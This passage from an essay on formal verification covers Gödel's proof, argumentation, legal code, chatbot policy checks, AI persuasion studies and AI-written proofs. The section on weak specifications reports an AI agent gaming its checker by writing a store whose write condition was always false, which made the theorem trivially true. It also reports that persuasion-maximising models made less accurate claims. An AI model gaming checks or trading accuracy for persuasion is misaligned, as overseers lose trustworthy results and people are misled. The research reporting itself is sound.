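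3. In Gödel's sense, a thing exists necessarily only if each of its essences must belong to something. Since nothing can be a round square, nothing can exist necessarily.
4. But Gödel's axioms make necessary existence positive, and they also imply that something could have any given positive property.

Anything follows from a contradiction, so these axioms prove both that God exists and that God doesn't. Scott's definition includes the missing requirement. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) reproduces Gödel's two handwritten pages with the inconsistent axioms highlighted.

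Scott's version implies that whatever is true is necessarily true, an awkward consequence that logicians call modal collapse. For example, if it rained in Paris this morning, it could not have stayed dry. Several logicians have changed the axioms to avoid this, and *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (2026) takes up the problem again. Anyone who finds modal collapse absurd has a reason to reject at least one of Scott's axioms, but the proof doesn't show which. The proof also doesn't show that any property is "positive" in the sense the axioms need, so a believer and an atheist can both accept the proof.

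### Arguments that attack each other

In everyday disputes, people raise objections and answer them. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a way to calculate which arguments survive. Take three arguments from a trial:

- **A:** The witness saw Tom in the bank, so he was there.
- **B:** The witness wasn't wearing her glasses, so we can't rely on what she saw.
- **C:** The witness was wearing contact lenses.

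C attacks B, and B attacks A. Dung's most cautious rule starts by accepting every argument that nothing attacks. It then adds each argument whose attackers all face an attack from an accepted argument, and repeats this until nothing changes:

{} → {C} → {A, C}

Nothing attacks C, so C stands. C defeats B, which was the only objection to A, so A stands as well.

Suppose a lawyer now adds D, that the witness's lenses were in their box at the time. D attacks C, and the calculation becomes

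{} → {D} → {B, D}

so A and C both fall. In an ordinary proof, by contrast, a further premise never removes a conclusion. If there were no D but B and C attacked each other, the cautious rule would accept nothing at all. Dung also defined more permissive rules, under which {A, C} and {B} are each a defensible position.

People have to supply the arguments and decide which attack which. The calculation uses only the letters and the attacks between them, so if a clerk recorded a remark about the witness's shoes as an unanswered attack on A, it would reject A. It also can't produce D if no lawyer thinks to look for the box.

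### Tax and benefit law as code

Legal rules give way to exceptions in much the same way. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, present a programming language designed for this. Their main example is an American tax rule about selling a home, which in simplified form is:

- The profit is tax-free if the seller owned the home and used it as a principal residence for at least two of the last five years.
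- The tax-free amount is at most $250,000.
- For a married couple who file a joint return and meet certain conditions, the maximum is $500,000.
- The exemption doesn't apply if the seller used it for another sale in the previous two years.

On a profit of $300,000, a single seller pays tax on $50,000, and a qualifying couple pays none. Someone who used the exemption last year pays tax on the full amount. In most programming languages, the programmer would have to put the checks for exceptions first. In Catala, the programmer can follow the order of the statute, with each piece of code beside the paragraph it translates, and the compiler works out which rule applies. If two conflicting rules apply to the same case and neither has priority, the user gets an error that points to both.

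Merigoux and his co-authors used the proof assistant F* to verify the most delicate step of the compiler, which turns exceptions into ordinary code. The work took one person-month and showed that the theorem they first planned to prove was false for their translation, so they proved a different one. The compiler runs a separate version of the code, which they compared with the verified version by eye. Each version is about 100 lines long.

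They also translated the French rules on family benefits, which come from 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. Their program gave the same results as the government's online simulator on their test cases. But when they read the simulator's published source code, they found that it ignored a rule exempting one-child families in overseas territories from an income limit. The simulator has since been corrected.

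No proof shows that a Catala program matches the law, because the law is written in ordinary language. Lawyers have to compare the two, and Merigoux and colleagues tested how well 18 French law students could do this. The students had never programmed and didn't know the American tax law that the code implemented. The researchers had reversed one comparison in the code, writing "at least" for "at most" or the other way round. After a short question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. Five of those seven had missed the error, though the researchers call the results very encouraging after a two-hour course.

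Programmers also make legal decisions without anyone noticing. French housing benefits go to more than 5.5 million recipients, cost about €18 billion a year and have six methods of calculation, according to slides by Merigoux (2022). *Experience report* (Merigoux, 2023) describes rebuilding the official system for calculating these benefits. *Rules, Computation and Politics* relies on a replica of the calculation and interviews with the civil servants who write the rules, because the researchers had no access to the official source code. It found that developers translating the law into code had made many small choices that were imprecise, simplified the rules or hid something. It also found that errors in the published legal texts are a normal part of administrative work.

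Merigoux and colleagues restrict Catala to rules that need little or no interpretation, but much of the law needs more. A contract may require "reasonable" notice or negotiation in "good faith". Two weeks' notice may be reasonable for a lodger but not for a factory's main supplier. A programmer can add a yes-or-no input called "notice was reasonable" and calculate what follows from it, but a court has to supply the answer. Replacing "reasonable" with "at least 30 days" would make the rule easy to check but would also change the law. Legislators often choose open terms so that courts can deal with cases nobody foresaw. Even the tax rule depends on "principal residence", which may be disputed if someone spends weekdays in a city flat and weekends in a country house.

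### Checking a chatbot's answers against a policy

Companies have rules too, and a chatbot that answers questions about them may get them wrong. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that looks for such mistakes. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains how it works:

1. A language model turns the company's policy document into logical rules and a list of variables, which the company reviews and tests.
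2. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the conversation into the same variables.
3. A logical check compares the translated answer with the rules.

Suppose the policy contains the rule

may work from home ⇔ at least 6 months' service and not on probation

An employee tells a chatbot that she has worked at her company for eight months, and it replies that she may work from home. If T is the policy, F the facts in the conversation and C the chatbot's claim, the answer is valid if T, F ⊢ C and invalid if T, F ⊢ not C. Here neither follows, because the conversation doesn't mention whether her probation is over, and the service can point out that the answer assumes it is. If she adds that it is over, the answer becomes valid.

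A "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who says he may hand in his homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. His claim can count as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The closest published measurement comes from Sam Bayless and colleagues (2025), whose method the service implements, according to *VERAFI* (2025). They reported more than 99% soundness on their benchmarks, meaning the system almost never passed an invalid statement as valid. To achieve this, they had a language model translate each statement several times and checked whether the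 translations agreed.

A checker can score high on soundness in this sense and still have low overall accuracy. Suppose it is given 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. If it passes 300 of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones, it stops 99% of the errors but leaves two thirds of the correct answers unconfirmed. A company's own policy may also be harder to translate than a benchmark.

AWS also promises "provable assurance" in the 2025 announcement, but only the third step is a proof. If the language model translates "I started in March" as three months' service when it is eight, the solver will reach a wrong answer by valid steps. AWS acknowledges that accuracy depends on the translation, and gives companies tests to check it. Bayless and colleagues' figure therefore measures how well the translation worked on their examples, and no theorem guarantees the same accuracy on others.

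### What experiments show about persuasion

People may not believe a chatbot's answer even if it is valid and true, so researchers have to test whether it persuades them by experiment. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final ratings between these people and a control group.

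Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, more than any of the other strategies, which included storytelling and moral appeals. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point. (Earlier studies disagree about personalisation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one that found messages tailored to people's psychological profiles significantly more persuasive.)

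The team also checked 466,769 of the models' claims, using another language model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

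Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with people who had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they helped to choose the issues. Again the measure was the shift in opinion compared with a control group:

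| Persuaders | Number | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The models' main advantage seems to have been volume. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to about the debaters' speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims only 75%. Whether participants thought their partner had lied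 had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a language model increased it by 21.3 pence.

These are strong results for text conversations between strangers, but the participants were paid survey-takers, and people may react differently to a friend or to someone in the same room. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

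The link between persuasion and inaccuracy may not last either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer model produced almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 study, and 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. That experiment tested only one model.

### Convincing and manipulating as specifications

Someone could try to write a specification from these results, such as "after reading this message, every listener's agreement rises by at least 10 points". Proving it would require an environment model of every listener. An average shift would not be enough, because listeners respond differently. In the 2026 study, 48% of the participants who began by opposing the opinion supported it after talking to a model, and the rest did not. People also disagree about what counts as convincing. If a conversation shifts someone's view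 by 13 points today but only 2 points of that shift remain next summer, it succeeds as a test of immediate change but nearly fails as a test of lasting change. A charity may not care about attitudes if people still don't donate.

"This does not manipulate" is harder still, because people disagree about what manipulation is. Requiring every claim to be true would not be enough. If a fund loses 60% of its value one year and gains 40% the next, £100 falls to £40 and recovers only to £56, yet a seller who mentions only the 40% gain has said nothing false. Requiring persuaders to reveal their aim would not be enough either, although *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that this reduces persuasion. A seller can admit that he wants a sale and still frighten an elderly customer into buying.

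Another possible rule is that the influence must be one that people would accept once they understand how it works. Checking this would require knowing what each person would think in a situation that hasn't happened. The models' use of so many claims is also hard to classify. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it might leave people better informed or give them more than they can absorb.

A developer can still formalise narrower rules, such as that a chatbot must disclose who pays for it and may quote only returns that appear in the fund's official records. A program could check both rules, but a chatbot that obeyed them could mention the gain of 40% and leave out the loss of 60%.

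## Experiments with specifications and proofs written by AI

A rule that takes one line to write can take years to prove of a real program. The standard example is seL4, the operating-system kernel that kept DARPA's hackers away from the quadcopter's controls. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the figures for 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of code. (About nine of those years went into general tools and proof libraries, leaving 11 for seL4 itself.)

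Labour wasn't the only obstacle. In 2020 Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol published a survey of 130 experts in formal methods. The experts chose engineers' lack of training more often than any other obstacle to industrial use.

AI systems can now do much of the work that required this training. If that is all they do, people will get many more proofs about the kinds of system they could already verify. To verify new kinds of system, AI would also have to help people state what they want and describe the world accurately.

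### Proofs in hours

In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark for "vericoding", in which a language model receives a formal specification and has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Scores on similar tests have since risen quickly. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) reports solving 176 of the 189 Lean tasks in the VERINA benchmark, up from an earlier best of 38, and all 62 tasks in CloverBench. These two benchmarks use different tasks from the 2025 one, so the scores aren't directly comparable, and most of their tasks involve a single function or algorithm.

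The same team's main experiment was much harder and involved key-value stores, databases that keep copies of their data on several servers. One of the seven specifications requires that customers always see their own changes. Suppose a customer has put three items in her basket, but the server that answers her next request has a record of only two. One solution is to include in each request the number of changes the customer has made, so that the server can detect when its copy is out of date.

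IDS, the team's system, builds the program and the proof together in small steps. The proof assistant Rocq lets a user leave gaps in both and still check that everything else fits, so the AI agents can detect early that a design won't work. When they get stuck, another agent looks at the failed attempts and suggests either an intermediate result to prove or a new design. For the specification of Chapar, one of the systems in which Fonseca and colleagues had looked for bugs, IDS first kept all of a server's data in one large object. The proof stalled because it had to deal with every item and message at once. IDS started again with a separate small table for each item, which split the proof into easy cases. This took 10 hours and $148, whereas experts had needed 9 to 12 months for the original.

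IDS completed all seven specifications, taking an average of 6.8 hours and $106 for each. Two leading coding agents with the same budget, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, each completed two. Tests alone would have been a poor substitute for the proofs. The researchers also gave Codex the formal specification, asked it only for a program, and picked the best of 100 attempts. The result was correct for one property out of four.

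People had written all seven specifications, six of them for this project with an expert's help. The specifications don't cover adding servers, recovering from faults or keeping logs, all of which a service like DynamoDB needs. Agarwal and colleagues say that writing the specification is the largest open problem.

Runtime Verification, the company that checked Ethereum's deposit contract, also uses AI provers on production cryptographic code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes how the company translates the code from Rust into Lean and uses two AI provers to complete the proofs. The specifications come from existing libraries, so the provers don't have to define what the code should do.

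On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI claims to have proved that a fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write a Lean version and check it.

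A blog post, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), compares this with an old rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the 166-page paper would have needed

40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 person-hours

The factor of 20 is a guess. OpenAI reported the 17 hours of elapsed time but not how much computing they involved, so nobody can work out the saving in cost. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. Quanta Magazine reported in September that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result, but that the result faced further scrutiny.

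### Specifications that a useless program meets

The sorting program that returned an empty list met its specification because, formally, "the output is in alphabetical order" means only that

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

and an empty list has no positions at which this could fail. The obvious repairs don't all work. If the input is Cleo, Ann, Bob, these outputs are possible:

| Specification | A wrong output that meets it |
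|---|---|
| The output is in order | The empty list |
| It is in order, and every name in it comes from the input | The empty list |
| It is in order, has as many names as the input, and every name comes from the input | Ann, Ann, Ann |
| It is in order, and each name occurs as often as in the input | None |

Experienced people can also miss gaps in a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification should also have required the result to include every shared element.

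An automatic test found this mistake. The test takes an input with a known correct output, changes the output and checks whether the specification rejects the changed version. For example, the correct output for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] is [2, 3], so a good specification should reject [2]. But somebody has to supply the correct examples, and the test finds only the kinds of mistake that its changes imitate.

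A weak specification is more dangerous when an AI system is searching for anything that the checker will accept. In one run of the key-value experiment, an agent wrote a store in which the condition for accepting a write was always false, which made the theorem trivially true. IDS normally runs an audit during the search to look for such tricks. With this audit, 20 of 21 runs succeeded. When the researchers audited only the final results, 7 of 21 did.

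Chip designers have the same difficulty with assertions, the short formal statements about a circuit that a model checker tries to prove. For the 8-bit adder, "the output is between 0 and 255" is true and easy to prove, but it would also be true if the circuit subtracted. In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to write assertions for 83 chip designs from their written specifications. Depending on the model, between 78% and 95% of the output had valid syntax. Many of the assertions could also be proved on the correct design. For example, GPT-5.2 wrote about 30 per design, and the model checker proved 22 of them.

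The team then planted 20 bugs in each design, one at a time, for example by reversing a condition. A bug counted as caught if it made at least one of the proved assertions false. In a typical run, the models' assertions caught between 5% and 12% of the bugs, and combining three runs raised the best result to only 18.5%. The planted bugs were small and artificial, and the models date from 2025, so newer models may do better. But the experiment shows that assertions can be valid and proved and still miss most of the planted bugs.

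AI does much better when people supply good assertions. In *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs*, Das, Jha and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in a RISC-V processor and showed GPT-5.5 the assertions that failed. It repaired up to 98% of single-line bugs and 93% of multi-line bugs. The team counted a bug as repaired when every assertion passed again, so a repaired design could still have bugs that the assertions don't catch. The team had also tried two published AI tools for writing assertions on parts of another chip, OpenTitan. Most of those assertions failed or passed with no clear pattern, and the team couldn't use them.

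### Errors in translation

Autoformalization, the translation of ordinary language into formal statements by an AI system, can introduce errors into the statement or the argument. In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that a language model perfectly translated only about a quarter of a sample of competition problems. Models have improved greatly since, but a proof assistant still can't check whether a translation is faithful, because it has no access to the original.

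Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The claim is true, but their proof was deliberately wrong. They factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model wrote a Lean proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. A user who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been mistaken.

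Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one step, the written paper claims a bound that uses four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. In another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They claim only that the Lean check doesn't show the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

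Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program stops. This is a worst-case result, so we can't infer from it how often a translator will fail on ordinary text. The examples from OpenAI's proof are better evidence of a practical problem.

A mistake in the statement matters more, because the proof then establishes a different claim. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover that Runtime Verification also uses, proved in Lean a statement listed as Erdős problem 124, one of many that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. The problem is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of different powers of certain numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. Mathematicians soon pointed out that the listed version counted 1 as one of the powers, which made it much easier than a version in a 1996 article by Erdős and three colleagues.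 Aristotle's proof was correct, but it left the harder version open.

### Bugs beside and beneath the proof

lean-zip is a program for compressing files. AI agents wrote its proof in Lean, including the theorem that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original:

decompress(compress(x)) = x

On its own, this would also be true of a program that copied every file without compressing it. In April 2026 a programmer had Claude search for bugs in lean-zip by running it 105 million times on generated inputs. sambowne and Spindler (2026), in *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27*, report that Claude found two bugs, both outside the verified code.

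One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archives, which nobody had verified. A specially made archive could stop the program from working. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on, and could make a program write past the end of its reserved memory. The runtime is part of the trusted base, so a proof about lean-zip assumes that it works. The search found no memory errors in the verified code itself, which agrees with what Fonseca and colleagues found in systems that people had verified by hand.

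Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if an AI prover writes nonsense, since the proof checker will reject it. This is nearly always true, but in July 2026 somebody published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved claim about whole numbers. Openwall (2026), a security site, reports that both Lean's kernel and an independent checker accepted it. The file used none of the usual ways of skipping checks and listed no extra axioms. Three days later a programmer traced the result to a bug in the kernel. Such bugs are rare, but an AI system that keeps trying until a checker accepts its proof is more likely than a person to run into one.

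### Will cheap proofs make verification common?

Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring verification into ordinary software engineering. He argues that bugs in most systems currently cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. AI makes proofs much cheaper and produces more code than people want to review. He would rather have a proof about that code than read it. He accepts that the hard part will then be writing the specification, but thinks this is far easier than writing a proof by hand.

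Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* is less optimistic. Galois sells verification to clients, so it would benefit from wider demand. It argues that a few kinds of system, such as compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small kernels, are easy to specify, and that verifying them is "merely expensive". But no one has a formal specification of a web browser or a word processor, and Galois doubts that anyone could write a precise and coherent one. The people who run a large system often have a two-page slide deck, or 7,000 pages of requirements that the system no longer follows. When Galois asks whether some unusual behaviour should be allowed, clients often say they have never thought about it.

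PDF is its most detailed example. The format has a published standard and billions of existing documents, and Galois spent several years trying to formalize it. Many documents break the standard slightly. When one won't open, people blame the program, so every PDF reader repairs such documents in its own way. Galois could not classify most documents in a large collection as clearly good or bad. Its formal specification described neither what existing readers do nor what everyone agreed they should do. A faster prover wouldn't have helped, because the disagreement was about what to prove.

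Lahiri thinks AI can help with this part of the work too. He points out that even a request to "remove duplicates" has two meanings. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one 2 or remove both. TiCoder, a system he helped to develop, generates several programs from a request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ and prompts the user to say which output is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. But only the user can say whether a specification is right. Most of this research has also used small, self-contained problems.

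The three positions are more compatible than they look. So far, AI provers have mostly succeeded on the kinds of system that Galois calls easy to specify, such as cryptographic routines and compression. Galois also notes that hardly any of the compilers and kernels in use today are verified, so making proofs easier to produce could greatly increase the amount of verified software without extending verification to new kinds of system. TiCoder can help when users know what they want but haven't said it, though it can't settle a disagreement between the makers of PDF readers. None of these experiments tested whether AI can narrow the model gap, for example by working out how slippery a road may become.

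### What a reader still has to check

A checked proof spares its reader the reasoning, but not the statement or its assumptions. Imagine that an AI system writes new software for a hospital's drug pump and supplies 50,000 lines of proof for the theorem

dose ≤ 30 milligrams

The hospital's engineers have to look up what "dose" means, but they don't have to read the 50,000 lines. If a dose is a single injection, the pump could give 30 milligrams every minute and the theorem would still be true. They also have to find the assumption that the drug spreads through at least 30 litres in the patient's body and ask a doctor whether it holds for children. They need to know that the pump runs the code the proof covers and that the checker ran on every part of the proof, which users of libcrux couldn't easily tell.

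Checking that a formal statement matches the intended problem takes much less reading than checking the whole proof, but it can still take an expert. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of one part of a Clay Institute problem about the mathematics behind particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists then checked whether the formal version, about a million lines of Lean, corresponded to the real problem. On 10 November they said that they were satisfied, but that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

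Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Lean accepts the code, but nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge admits that he doesn't fully understand parts of the argument and that his own summary of them may make no sense. If the file states the hypothesis correctly, mathematicians can rely on the result despite these gaps in his understanding.

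Engineers usually need more than the result, because they have to change their systems. If the hospital starts treating patients in whom the drug spreads through only 20 litres, someone has to change the volume assumed in the proof. Lean will then reject any step that no longer follows, but the engineers still have to decide whether to lower the dose, slow the pump or exclude those patients.
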